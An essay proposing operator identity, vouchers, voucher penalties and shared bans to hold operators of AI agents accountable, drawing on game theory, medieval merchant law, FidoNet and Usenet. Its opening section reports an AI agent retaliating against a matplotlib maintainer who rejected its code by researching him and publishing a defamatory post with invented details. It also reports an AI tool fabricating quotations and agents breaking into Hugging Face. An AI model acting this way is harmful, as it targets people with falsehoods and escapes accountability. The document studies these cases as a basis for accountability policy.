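# Vouching and network-wide exclusion as ways to hold the operators of AI agents accountable

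## What is the proposal, and which problem prompted it?

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions online, such as posting, buying things or submitting code, with little or no step-by-step direction from a person. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running, writes its instructions and controls its accounts. A site that deals with the agent often does not know who the operator is. If the agent does harm, the site can close its account, but the operator can then open another, and other sites may never hear about the harm.

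Two old devices, vouching and network-wide exclusion, might help hold the people who run AI agents accountable. Under vouching, a site admits a newcomer because somebody it already trusts answers for them. Under network-wide exclusion, many independent sites refuse a person because of what that person did on one of them. Amateur computer networks, Usenet, email providers and the companies that issue website certificates have all tried versions of one or both, with mixed results. No single programme sets out the whole proposal. Its parts come from legal scholars, computer scientists, the drafters of a US Senate bill and a software maintainer whom an agent attacked in February 2026.

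### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. As Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a surge of poor machine-written contributions had led the project to require that all new code have a human behind it who could show that they understood the change. In February an account named crabby-rathbun, which went by "MJ Rathbun", proposed a change to speed up three parts of the library. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software by Peter Steinberger. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the program breaks a user's goal into steps, finds and installs tools, and works around obstacles.

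Shambaugh closed the pull request. It addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), and matplotlib keeps such issues open so that beginners can learn from them. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up this issue than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth merging, whoever submitted it.

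Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026) is the agent's own log of what came next. It records a 36 per cent speed-up and a refusal because the issue was for human contributors. The agent then searched Shambaugh's history on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, and found that the project had accepted a 25 per cent speed-up from him. It used this to allege hypocrisy in a blog post, and linked to the post on the closed request. The log lists these steps under "Counterattack". The post attributed the refusal to insecurity and fear of replacement, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology and kept sending code to other projects.

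Shambaugh used a reader's instructions to reconstruct the account's activity on GitHub. The account posted continuously for about 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night, and the attack came eight hours in. He takes this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern is certainly good evidence that software was doing the posting, but it is weaker evidence that nobody had told the software to attack, because an operator could have sent it a message at any point.

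The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the whole thing as a "social experiment". The operator said the aim was to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see all of its activity. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. Most of their messages to the agent were five or ten words long, and when the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it to act more professionally.

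The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the plain-English file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent itself can edit. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to hold strong opinions, not to stand down, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh remarks that this is tame compared with the elaborate tricks people normally need to make a model misbehave. The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

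Outsiders can't verify any of this. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was only posing as an agent. These are guesses, though he lists the evidence for each. Which of these is true matters less for accountability, because one anonymous person controlled the accounts in all three cases.

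It is also unclear how often such incidents happen. Matias (2026), writing in November, expected both accidental and deliberate harassment by agents to become more common, and was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples.

### Where responsibility went missing

Shambaugh closed the request, published a rebuttal, asked the operator to switch the agent off, and asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a record. The account then went quiet. But he had nobody to sue and no way to warn other projects about the person behind the account, and nothing prevented that person from starting again under another name. He had found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. A court could perhaps have ordered GitHub to hand over what it knew, but for an account that existed only for the agent, that may not have included the operator's name.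 The operator stated that the worst outcome for an unwelcome agent was a closed request and a blocked account.

The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh counts this, by contrast, as the system working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to lose.

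Four roles help to show where things broke down in the Rathbun affair.

- The **operator** had the most control and was the one party nobody could identify.
- The **developer** is whoever made the AI model or the agent software, and in this case there were several. Steinberger wrote OpenClaw but did not run this copy of it. Shambaugh points out that the software already sat on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, so no central actor could shut such agents down. The companies behind the models each saw only a slice of the traffic.
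- The **platform** is a site on which agents act and which can admit or refuse them. GitHub hosted the code request, the comment and the blog, which gave it more power to intervene than anyone except the operator. What it could act on was an account, though, and an account is easy to replace. Moltbook, a social site for agents where this one had spent some time, asked for no more than an unverified account on X.
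- The **voucher** is a party that tells platforms an operator can be trusted, and that may pay for it if this proves wrong. Nobody held this role. No one had to put their own name behind the operator before the agent began approaching strangers' projects.

Two months before the attack, participants at a workshop in Washington had warned of a "traceability crisis". The Institute for Security and Technology's account, *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), explains that login systems and activity logs assume an identifiable human behind each action, which fails when agents work across many tools and organisations. The group divided responsibility among builders, integrators, platforms and users. Because nobody can end up responsible when so many share responsibility, the group favoured assigning it in advance, for instance through strict liability, under which a party pays for harm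 whether or not it was at fault.

TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* endorses the security writer Bruce Schneier's simpler rule that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, just as it treats an employee who signs contracts in a company's name. This seems right as far as it goes. The crabby-rathbun account objected that an operator cannot retrain or dismiss an agent as a boss can an employee, and can do little more than add a note to its instructions. But an operator can turn the agent off, and this one could have done so on the day the post appeared. A harder problem is that, as Shambaugh observes, whoever deployed the agent is responsible in theory, but in practice no one can find out whose computer it runs on.

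### Four parts, with different backers

Shambaugh asked for policy on AI identification, operator liability and the tracing of ownership, together with duties on platforms to enforce the rules. Vouchers and shared bans were not on his list. The proposal takes over his demand for a traceable operator and adds a way of imposing consequences that does not depend on a court. It has four parts:

1. **A stable identity for the operator.** The same identifier follows the operator from platform to platform and from one agent to the next. It need not be a public name.
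2. **A voucher.** Someone whom platforms already know states that the operator can be trusted.
3. **A penalty for the voucher.** If the operator misbehaves, the voucher loses something, such as money, standing or the right to vouch for others.
4. **Bans that other platforms honour.** An operator whom one platform excludes finds other doors closed too.

A platform or a legislature could adopt only some of these measures, but some depend on others. Penalizing those who vouch requires a vouching system, and a shared ban list is of little use unless it lists identifiers that stay the same.

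Identifying who is behind an agent has the most support. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose "identity binding", which means authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to the licence plates and registries that connect cars to drivers, and stress that the link can be kept visible only to authorised parties. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the same goal "thin" identification and compare it to the rules that require banks to check who their customers are. They propose a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run. Its actions would have legal force only if they carried the company's digital certificate, which would lead back to the owners.

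In August, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) proposed a registry for agents. Investigators traced that attack to OpenAI, but the next attacker may hide better. Under the proposal, an agent registers with a third party, which records the person responsible and issues a pseudonymous identifier. Anyone who deals with the agent sees only the identifier, but someone the agent has harmed can ask the registry to trace it to that person. The scheme nearly solves the problem of identifying who is responsible for an agent, but it has no voucher who is penalized for mistakes and no shared bans.

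Support for vouching is more scattered, and some of it is for a slightly different idea. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats an agent's reputation as a collection of signed credentials from other agents, each about a particular kind of work. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill, relies on certification. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), approval by a recognised body would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so the law would assume the agent complies until someone shows otherwise. Such credentials attest to an agent's skill or its compliance with rules. Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch, a tool that open-source maintainers use to vouch for contributors, is closer to one person answering for another.

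The voucher's penalty has the least support of the four. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers can be incompetent or captured by those they certify, and they suggest oversight and transparency. The Senate bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set requirements for certifying bodies. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) comes closer to a real penalty. In its economic model, an agent weighs what it could gain by cheating against the future business that a good reputation would bring, and a forfeitable stake gives it more to lose by cheating. But the stake depends on the agent's own conduct, so the model does not cover penalising a third party for someone else's behaviour.

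The closest thing to a shared ban now in operation is a shared record of reputation. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of agents' identity, reputation and validation, and its contracts have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Agents can use the registries to leave feedback on one another for others to consult. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that on every blockchain researchers measured, one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent over a trust threshold of 90. Scores this easy to raise would be a poor basis for excluding anyone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that tracking past conduct works only where identity persists, since an agent could otherwise return under a new one.

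### How a platform can check an identity

All four parts require platforms to be able to verify an operator's identity. Neither a name typed into a form nor the label a program attaches to its own web requests proves that identity. Tech Policy Press compares such labels to a person in costume shouting that they are a police officer, when what is needed is a badge that can be looked up.

Digital signatures supply the badge. The operator's software generates two linked numbers, a private key *sk*, which the operator keeps secret, and a public key *pk*, which anyone may have. Working back from the public key to the private one is infeasible with known methods and ordinary computers. To sign a message *m*, the software combines it with the private key:

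*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

The platform then runs a check that needs only the public key:

Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) = true or false

The check succeeds only if the holder of the matching private key signed exactly that message, character for character. To stop an impostor from reusing an old signature, the platform first sends a random number it has never used before, which the operator's software must sign.

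This shows that the same key is in use today as last week, but not who holds it, and anyone can generate a new key pair in a fraction of a second. So somebody has to connect the key to a person. A voucher can do this by signing a statement, called a credential, such as "I know the holder of this public key, and I vouch for them until June." The platform then checks the voucher's signature on the credential, the operator's signature on the random number, and whether the voucher has revoked the credential, meaning withdrawn it early.

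If matplotlib had required all this in February, the project would have rejected the agent's request unread unless it came with a credential from a voucher the project recognised. After the attack, Shambaugh could have complained to that voucher, who could have revoked the credential. Any other project that checked would then have refused the operator's key. Shambaugh still would not have known the operator's name, but the voucher might have, and would have had a reason to care what the agent did next.

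## When would the threat of exclusion change what an operator does?

If every other project had refused the matplotlib attacker's key, the operator could still have generated a new one and looked for a new voucher. Exclusion hurts an operator only as much as starting over does. Economists encountered the same weakness around 2001 in auction sites and support forums, where people dealt with strangers, and merchants in medieval Europe had faced it long before.

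### What cheap names cost newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, retell the story of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members discovered the deception, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which banished her, and then to another group, where she was last heard claiming to be dying of AIDS. In a second case, someone who said she was 15 deceived about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Afterwards members agreed to prove that they were parents of premature babies, and the suspicion put off some innocent newcomers.

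Friedman and Resnick model this as a game. In each round, a large population pairs off at random, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other player loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and new ones replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell a renamed cheat from a real newcomer.

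If players could not change their names, a mild rule would be enough to make everyone cooperate and earn 1 per round. Each player would cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the last round. If players can change names freely, this rule fails because a cheat can return in the next round as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence. That works in theory, but one malicious player or one typing mistake would then end cooperation for everybody.

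A harsher treatment of newcomers survives such accidents. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them just often enough to make an old name with a clean record worth keeping. Friedman and Resnick call this paying your dues. On eBay it could mean waiting for your cheque to clear while the seller ships to known buyers at once. The average payoff falls to

1 − α/(2 − α)

so if a tenth of the players leave each round, about 5 per cent of the value of full cooperation disappears. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where mistakes sometimes happen, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. Distrust of newcomers is therefore the price of letting people change their names, and a site cannot design it away while names stay free.

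An entry fee would let players trust newcomers from the start, but a fee large enough to deter wealthy players from cheating can keep poor ones out. In one of the paper's examples, wealthy players feel a fee one hundredth as much as poor ones, and a player stays for ten rounds on average. Cheating once brings an extra 1, so the fee must be at least 100 to deter the wealthy. The poor then stay away, because a lifetime of full cooperation is worth only 10 to them. Players could instead post a bond that they forfeit if they misbehave, but somebody has to judge who has misbehaved.

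They recommend that an intermediary issue each person at most one identifier per "arena", without revealing whose it is. People may still appear under ordinary names, but others treat those names badly, so honest players use the one-per-person identifiers. If many support groups declared themselves a single arena, exclusion from one could mean exclusion from all, which would in effect be network-wide exclusion. The scheme depends on an intermediary who can tell that two applicants are different people.

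### Why members cannot simply vouch for one another

Letting existing members vouch for new ones could remove the need for the intermediary. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed why this can fail, and its title became the field's name for one party posing as many. In the paper's setting, computers know each other only through messages and have no trusted authority. Each computer can accept newcomers it has tested itself, or newcomers vouched for by members already accepted.

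Testing means giving each member a task that one machine could not do for two members at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each and pass as any number of members.

Vouching inherits these problems. If members accept anyone for whom *q* existing members vouch, then *q* colluding attackers can admit as many false members as they like. Even one weak attacker can exploit the rule if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, the attacker can introduce itself to each group of ten under a different name and gain 100 identities, each with the required ten vouchers.

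Douceur was writing about file storage and similar systems. Unlike the computers in those systems, a person who vouches can meet the applicant, or may have worked with them for years. So the proof does not rule out vouching among people, but it does mean that a chain of vouchers is worth little if nobody checked the people at its start. Penalties alone don't fix this, because a fake voucher that took no effort to create loses nothing by being excluded.

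Douceur also warns that a system can depend on outside authorities without its designers realizing it. One storage system identified each machine partly by its internet address, and so depended on the bodies that hand out addresses. A proposed privacy feature for a newer version of the address system would have removed much of the protection this gave. A platform that counts phone numbers or payment cards depends on phone companies and banks in the same way.

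### A model of the operator's choice

The model that follows comes from none of these works. It is a simple construction with made-up figures, meant to show which quantities matter.

An operator gains *g* from misconduct. Platforms catch the operator and put them on a shared ban list with probability *p*. Access to all platforms is worth *V* to the operator, and a share *f* of that value lies with platforms that honour the list. A new identity costs *c*, counting money, time and any poor treatment while it is new. An operator on the list takes the cheaper way out, which is either to accept the ban and lose *fV* or to pay *c* and start again. So exclusion deters when

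*p* × min(*fV*, *c*) > *g*

Suppose an operator would earn $500 from misconduct and have a 30 per cent chance of being listed for it. Full access is worth $10,000 to the operator, and 60 per cent of that value comes from platforms that honour the list.

| Cost of a new identity | What a listing costs the operator | Expected loss from misconduct | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | $1.50 | No |
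| $1,000 | $1,000 | $300 | No |
| $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,200 | Yes |
| No new identity available | $6,000 | $1,800 | Yes |

If a new identity costs $5, an excluded operator loses only $5, even if platforms catch every offender and every platform on the internet honours the list. On these figures, recruiting more platforms or improving detection cannot deter the operator until a new identity costs more than about $1,670.

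Above that level the other requirements are modest. At $4,000 the list would deter this operator even if it covered just over a sixth of the value of access, or if platforms caught only 13 per cent of offenders. This assumes that platforms rarely list the innocent, since an operator who may be banned anyway has less reason to behave.

But *c* can fall on honest people too. If a platform raises the cost of a new identity with a flat fee of $1,700, every newcomer pays, which is the dilemma of Friedman and Resnick's entry fee. The useful kind of cost falls only on people who come back after a ban, and imposing it requires somebody who can recognise them.

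### Operators with nothing to lose, and the merchants' answer

An operator who wants to make one attack and leave has little use for future access. If access is worth $300 to that operator, losing 60 per cent of it costs $180, and the expected loss is $54. Raising the price of a new identity doesn't help, because this operator never buys one. The threat also fails when an attack is very profitable. With the earlier figures, a ban could take at most $6,000 from an operator, so misconduct worth more than $1,800 would pay even if returning were impossible.

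Medieval trade had the same difficulty. Merchants from distant towns lent each other money at fairs, although no court had power over both sides. According to one theory, the fair's own court kept a record of cheats, and other merchants refused to deal with them. Greif, in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, doubts that this could have been enough. A merchant near the end of his life had little to lose from exclusion. A younger one could cheat and then trade through relatives or hired agents. Nobody carried reliable identification, and a peasant who lived nearby could borrow once and disappear.

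Greif argues that merchants relied instead on what he calls the community responsibility system. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice told a Florentine court that the heirs of a man named Ubaldo Viscount owed her money. Pisa refused to pay, and the court allowed retaliation against all of Pisa. Under such rulings a town could seize the goods of any merchant from the debtor's town. Judges favoured their own citizens, but one citizen's default now endangered everyone else's goods and future trade, so a town usually lost less by punishing the defaulter. The charters of Pontefract, Leeds and Great Yarmouth required a defaulter to compensate any neighbour whose goods had been seized. A defaulter who refused lost his property and his place in the town.

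This arrangement dealt with old age, because a town outlives its merchants and its younger members still want to trade. It also dealt with identification, because merchants from one town travelled and lodged together and witnessed each other's contracts, so a stranger could find out who belonged where. In Greif's formal model, the arrangement holds under two conditions. The debtor's town must value its future trade, together with the goods at risk, more than the cost of settling the claim. The lender's town must value future lending more than what it could gain by seizing everything at once.

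Charters and treaties support this account well. By 1256, towns with about 65 per cent of England's urban population had charters that provided for such seizures. Rules of 1260 let the Champagne fairs, the main international fairs of the time, ban a defaulter, and also the defaulter's compatriots if their home authorities did not enforce payment.

Greif's work on another group of merchants, the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean, is more contested. He argued that they kept each other honest through a closed coalition. Edwards and Ogilvie counter that the traders also used courts and went into business with outsiders, and that none of his examples shows such a coalition. Greif replies in *The Maghribi traders* that he had always acknowledged their use of courts. The dispute does not affect the evidence from the charters, but it is a reason not to cite medieval merchants as proof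 that exclusion works without courts. The towns had courts too, and could confiscate a citizen's house.

A voucher resembles such a town in that it outlasts any one client's plans, can know who its clients are, and suffers when one of them misbehaves. It has less power over them, though, because it can withdraw a credential but can seize only what they deposited in advance. Against an operator who wants to make a single attack, a voucher therefore helps mostly by checking the operator before vouching.

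Greif finds that the merchants' system applied to breaches a court could verify, such as an unpaid debt, and finds no sign of it where one party had wide discretion. By analogy, penalties on vouchers should work better when an agent keeps sending messages after a site has told it to stop than when it publishes a blog post that may or may not be defamatory.

### What careful vouching costs

Suppose 2 per cent of a voucher's clients would misbehave if it accepted everyone, and a check costing $40 per client cuts this to 0.5 per cent. Platforms again catch 30 per cent of offenders, and each listed client costs the voucher $20,000.

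Without checks, the voucher's expected penalty is 2% × 30% × $20,000 = $120 per client. With checks, it is $30. A check costs $40 and cuts the expected penalty by $90, so a sensible voucher checks its clients. It must then charge each client at least $70 to cover the check and the remaining expected penalty.

The voucher's behaviour would change abruptly if the penalty fell below about $8,900 per listed client. Checks would then cost more than they save, and the voucher would do better to approve everyone unchecked and pay the occasional penalty. As with operators, the cost of starting again under another name limits the penalty. If a disgraced voucher can do that for $500, its real penalty is $500 even if the official one is higher, and checking a client saves it only $2.25.

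So anything that makes vouchers careful also puts a price on entry. A price of $70 is negligible to a company that earns $10,000 from access, but it keeps out an honest student who may value a weekend's trial of an agent at only $50. The $70 doesn't deter anyone by itself, because a banned operator would pay it again. Deterrence depends on vouchers recognising the operator and refusing to vouch.

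The price also rises for applicants who are hard to assess. If the voucher thinks an applicant has a 5 per cent chance of misbehaving even after the check, the expected penalty is $300 and the break-even fee is $340. A voucher that charges everyone $70 will turn that applicant away. It may be wrong about them, but it has little reason to find out, because a good client brings in $70 and a bad one can cost it $20,000. The people it refuses will often have no employer to confirm who they are, come from countries whose records it can't read, or be running odd experiments. Platforms could require vouchers to take such applicants, but everyone else's fees would then have to cover the losses.

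Large operators have reason to leave. Greif finds that rich merchants helped to end community responsibility. They could trade on their own names and on property they held abroad, so they gained little from the system, yet their goods could still be seized for other people's debts. London's merchants had won an exemption as early as the 1130s. Vouchers could lose their large clients in a similar way. Suppose half of a voucher's clients are firms with a 0.1 per cent rate of misconduct after checks, and half are hobbyists with a rate of 0.9 per cent. In a shared pool, each client pays $70. If the firms persuade platforms to admit them on their own reputation, the hobbyists' fee rises to $94.

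The growth of English towns caused another problem that vouchers would recognise. Fewer people knew who belonged to each town, so country people could pose as townsmen when they borrowed. At the fair of St Ives in 1275, merchants from Leicester who were held liable for Thomas Coventry's debt argued that he had never belonged to their town. Coventry then arrived, said that he was from Leicester, and sued the people who had said otherwise.

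### Operators who foresee no harm

Everything so far assumes that an operator weighs a gain against a risk. The MJ Rathbun operator denied ordering the attack on Shambaugh, and if that is true, the operator made no decision to attack that a threat could have changed. A threat might still change how much care an operator takes beforehand.

Suppose that reading an agent's posts before it publishes them would take $50 worth of the operator's time and prevent a 5 per cent chance of serious harm. If a new identity costs $4,000 and the operator's expected loss from causing harm is $1,200, then reading the posts is worth $60 to the operator, so the operator should do it. But an operator who believes the chance of harm is one in a thousand would value it at only $1.20 and wouldn't do it. Only enormous penalties would change that operator's decision, and they would fall on people who had simply misjudged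 a new technology.

A voucher with hundreds of clients can judge the danger better, because it learns how often things go wrong. It could sign only for clients who agree to review their agents' public posts, and a client would then follow the rule even if it thought the danger was smaller. This seems a stronger argument for vouching than deterring deliberate wrongdoers, many of whom would lie to the voucher anyway. Exclusion also has some use after a careless accident, because it can stop the agent from doing the same thing elsewhere.

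### Punishing people for what others did

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson makes a general case for this approach. Liptak, in *Is the group responsible for the individual's crime?*, quotes him as arguing that the law may punish members of a group without thinking them guilty, because they are well placed to spot and control the person who is, and the threat gives them a reason to do so. Levinson also doubts that the people punished this way are always innocent, since some of them could have stopped the wrongdoer or warned others. Similar reasoning goes back to classical Athens. Lanni (2017), in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, concludes that the Athenians saw collective punishment mainly as a practical means of deterrence.

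*Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023) offers some experimental support. In its game, players paid into a common pot and saw the exact total, but had only unreliable information about who had paid what. They could commit in advance to a punishment for the whole group if the total fell short. Players cooperated more under this arrangement than with no punishment or with punishment aimed at individuals. Platforms that can't see who is behind an agent have a similar problem. But these players had agreed to be punished, and their agreement was part of why the arrangement worked.

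Liptak's article also gives the moral objection that responsibility belongs to the person who did the act. It cites a grandmother evicted from public housing because her grandson sold drugs from the flat. George Fletcher, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that a tribe may have a duty to help a government, but denies that the government may therefore threaten to destroy the tribe. In medieval practice, people with even less influence over the offender could be held liable. University students in Bologna asked for protection from seizure over their compatriots' debts as early as 1155.

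Another objection is that self-interest and bigotry often motivate the enforcers of collective sanctions, as Dillbary and Miceli's *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023) finds. Platforms that could exclude a whole group of operators because of one member might use that power to get rid of rivals or unpopular people.

Unlike the grandmother, a paid voucher chose to answer for its client and set its own price. Charging it for a bad client is close to holding a guarantor to a guarantee, so the moral objection has little force. The same is true, though less certainly, of a friend who vouches without pay, since the friend may not understand the risk and may find it awkward to refuse.

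If platforms punish a voucher by refusing everyone it has vouched for, a hobbyist can lose access because of something a stranger did. FidoNet, an amateur computer network, faced a related question when it held system operators responsible for their users. Merchants in a medieval town could press their own court to make a debtor pay, but clients of the same voucher may not know each other's names. Levinson's argument depends on the people punished being able to watch and restrain the offender. It therefore supports taking the voucher's money or its right to sign new credentials, but gives almost no support to cancelling the credentials of clients who did nothing wrong.

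## How did FidoNet and Usenet punish operators for what their users did?

FidoNet and Usenet each passed messages between thousands of computers with different owners. When somebody caused trouble on either network, usually only the owner of the computer they had posted from could identify them or shut them out, and that owner might live on another continent and not care. Both networks therefore punished the owner. FidoNet's officials could remove a computer from the network's list of computers, while Usenet had no officials or list and relied on volunteers who deleted messages.

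### FidoNet's list and its coordinators

A bulletin board was usually a personal computer connected to a telephone line so that strangers could dial in by modem, leave messages and copy files. Its owner was the system operator, or sysop. FidoNet's software let these boards phone one another at night and exchange mail. The network began in 1984 as a few friends swapping messages. By June 1989, when it adopted version 4.07 of its policy, volunteers were running more than 5,000 systems on six continents (FidoNet, 1989).

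A board belonged to FidoNet if it was listed in the nodelist, a file of recognised systems' addresses that the coordinators issued every week. An unlisted board could send mail but could not receive replies.

A Network Coordinator managed the boards in one area, usually one where phone calls were charged at the local rate. Regional Coordinators supervised the networks, Zone Coordinators supervised the regions, and an International Coordinator published the official list of boards. Most coordinators were appointed by the level above, but Regional Coordinators elected their Zone Coordinator. Regional and Zone Coordinators could replace the coordinators directly below them.

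To get an entry, a sysop sent the local coordinator a request through FidoNet itself, which proved that the board worked. The request had to include the sysop's name, city and voice telephone number as well as the board's number. The coordinator kept these details confidential and passed them only to a successor.

### What a sysop answered for

A sysop was responsible for all mail that entered FidoNet through their board, whoever had written it. In the policy's words, "If a user is annoying, the sysop is annoying." The rule covered callers, other networks whose mail the board let in, and "points", which were private systems that exchanged mail through a listed board but were not listed themselves. If any of this mail broke the rules, the sysop had to fix the problem.

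FidoNet sysops could hardly answer for their users' mail without seeing it, so they had the right to review whatever passed through their machines. Sending encrypted mail through other people's boards without everyone's permission was an offence, because encryption made review impossible. It was also an offence for a sysop to disclose what was in somebody else's private mail, but users still had less privacy because sysops were held accountable. A voucher who has to answer for strangers' AI agents would have the same reason to read what the agents send.

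FidoNet called removal from the list excommunication. Coordinators often removed a board only because it had failed to answer during the nightly mail hour, not to punish it. They could do this without notice, since they normally gave notice through the same mail. But they could also remove a board for cause, and helping an excommunicated system get round its removal was an offence too. For example, a sysop who kept supplying an excommunicated friend with the network's conference messages was likely to lose their own entry.

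Without that rule, a banned sysop could easily have escaped exclusion by becoming a point behind a friend's board. The rule still let the friend take the banned sysop in, but only by risking their own membership. A voucher would take a very similar risk under the present proposal.

### "Excessively annoying"

FidoNet summed up its idea of justice in two commandments, "Thou shalt not excessively annoy others" and "Thou shalt not be too easily annoyed." The drafters kept the standard vague so that coordinators could adapt it as the network grew. A new sysop would almost certainly annoy somebody, but this became excessive only if it continued after someone had pointed it out. Deliberately falsifying mail, however, could be excessive the first time.

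A dispute between sysops went through these steps:

1. The complainant first contacted the other sysop directly, preferably by voice. Coordinators rejected any complaint that skipped this step.
2. If that failed, the complainant wrote to the Network Coordinators of both sysops and enclosed evidence, usually copies of messages. The deadline was 60 days after discovering who was responsible and, unless the act was plainly illegal, 120 days after the incident.
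3. The coordinator had 30 days to decide.
4. The loser had two weeks to appeal to the Regional Coordinator, who ruled on the existing documents and did not investigate afresh.
5. Further appeals went to the Zone Coordinator, whose ruling a majority of the Regional Coordinators could reverse, and then to the International Coordinator, whose ruling the Zone Coordinators could reverse.

Each appeal had its own 30-day limit, and a case that went to the top would take 162 days if everyone used all the time allowed. A board that its coordinator had removed apparently stayed off the list until someone reinstated it. These terms are still better than what most people get today when a website closes their account.

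The policy closed with eight short case histories, all dating from its previous version, which coordinators could use as precedents. In one, the Case of the Crooked Node, a sysop used network mail for unethical business, and the Network Coordinator dropped the board. The sysop then asked the Regional Coordinator for an independent entry, outside any local network. The Regional Coordinator checked with the Network Coordinator and refused.

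In FidoNet's Case of the Busy Beaver, a shop used its board to mail advertisements to large numbers of other boards. Its Network Coordinator asked it to leave. The shop then applied to the Regional Coordinator, who let it back onto the network with an independent entry. The case history doesn't include a reason for this decision. A Network Coordinator's ban therefore covered the whole network only if the Regional Coordinator agreed with it.

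In the Case of the Sysop Twit, the owners of several local boards all regarded one caller as a twit. He bought his own system and applied for an entry in the nodelist, but the Network Coordinator refused, and nobody appealed. This is about as close as FidoNet came to the kind of exclusion proposed for agent operators, since his reputation on those boards kept him from joining the network as an operator. The refusal also seems inconsistent with FidoNet's policy, under which a system that met the written requirements qualified for the nodelist and coordinators could not add other requirements.

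In the Bouncing Board case, a sysop set up a board to promote a charity on a machine that was also used for other work. When he was away, his colleagues often forgot to restart the board, so it kept missing its mail. The coordinator eventually removed it and refused his later requests, so although he had meant no harm, he ended up no better off than the crooked businessman.

### Why the bans held

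The bans held because rejoining was awkward. A sysop could easily get a second phone line, but the policy tied boards to places. Coordinators could not list a new board in an area that another network covered, and had to pass the request to that network's coordinator. An excommunicated sysop's new application would therefore go to the person who had removed them. That coordinator already knew their name and voice number, and the policy encouraged coordinators to phone a board before listing it. Unless the sysop lied or borrowed a friend's name, starting again was about as much trouble as moving house.

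This worked because local networks were small enough that a coordinator could know most of the sysops, and the sysops in a city could compare notes on a difficult caller. When a board was excommunicated, its callers also lost their FidoNet mail there, even if they had done nothing wrong, but in a town with several boards they could dial another one.

Sysops who disliked their coordinator, however, had few remedies. Only coordinators could vote on a new policy. Members of a network could elect a local coordinator, but the Regional Coordinator did not have to accept the result. Some coordinators held two posts at once, which removed a level of appeal. The policy discouraged this but did not forbid it. Anyone who kept filing trivial complaints could have a complaint filed against them.

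Much of the document seems to have been written by people tired of quarrels. It limited attempts to impeach a Zone Coordinator to one a year, so that the holder could interpret the policy instead of defending themselves. In the case called the Mark of the Devil, a coordinator refused a board that the record links with hacking, obscene material and voodoo rites. The International Coordinator dismissed the appeal because the sysop had skipped a level, and nobody with authority ever considered whether voodoo was a reason to keep somebody out.

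### Usenet and its cancel messages

Usenet is a collection of discussion groups with no central computer. Each participating site, such as a university or an internet provider, runs a news server that stores copies of messages and passes new ones to neighbouring servers, which pass them on to theirs. Skirvin (1999), in *Cancel Messages*, a guide for users and administrators, stresses that each site decides for itself which sites to accept messages from and which commands to obey.

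One of those commands is the cancel message. It carries the ID of an earlier message, and a server that honours it deletes that message. Usenet's designers meant it to let authors withdraw their own messages. But servers checked only whether a cancel appeared to come from the author, so anyone who could forge a header could delete anyone's messages.

In the mid-1990s volunteers began to use this weakness against spam, which on Usenet meant posting the same message over and over. They tried to leave content out of it. Falk and Southwick (1998), in the *Net Abuse FAQ*, defined spam by quantity alone, with a threshold of roughly 20 copies. For messages that went to several groups at once, volunteers used a measure called the Breidbart Index. If someone posts *k* copies of a message, and copy *i* goes to *n*ᵢ groups, then

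BI = √*n*₁ + √*n*₂ + … + √*n*ₖ

Nine copies that each went to four groups scored 9 × 2 = 18 and were safe. A tenth copy would bring the score to 20, and the volunteers would probably cancel all ten. This was a far clearer rule than "excessively annoying", and anyone with access to a news server could check it. It was also easier to game, and one well-known canceller refused to name a number because spammers would stop one short of it.

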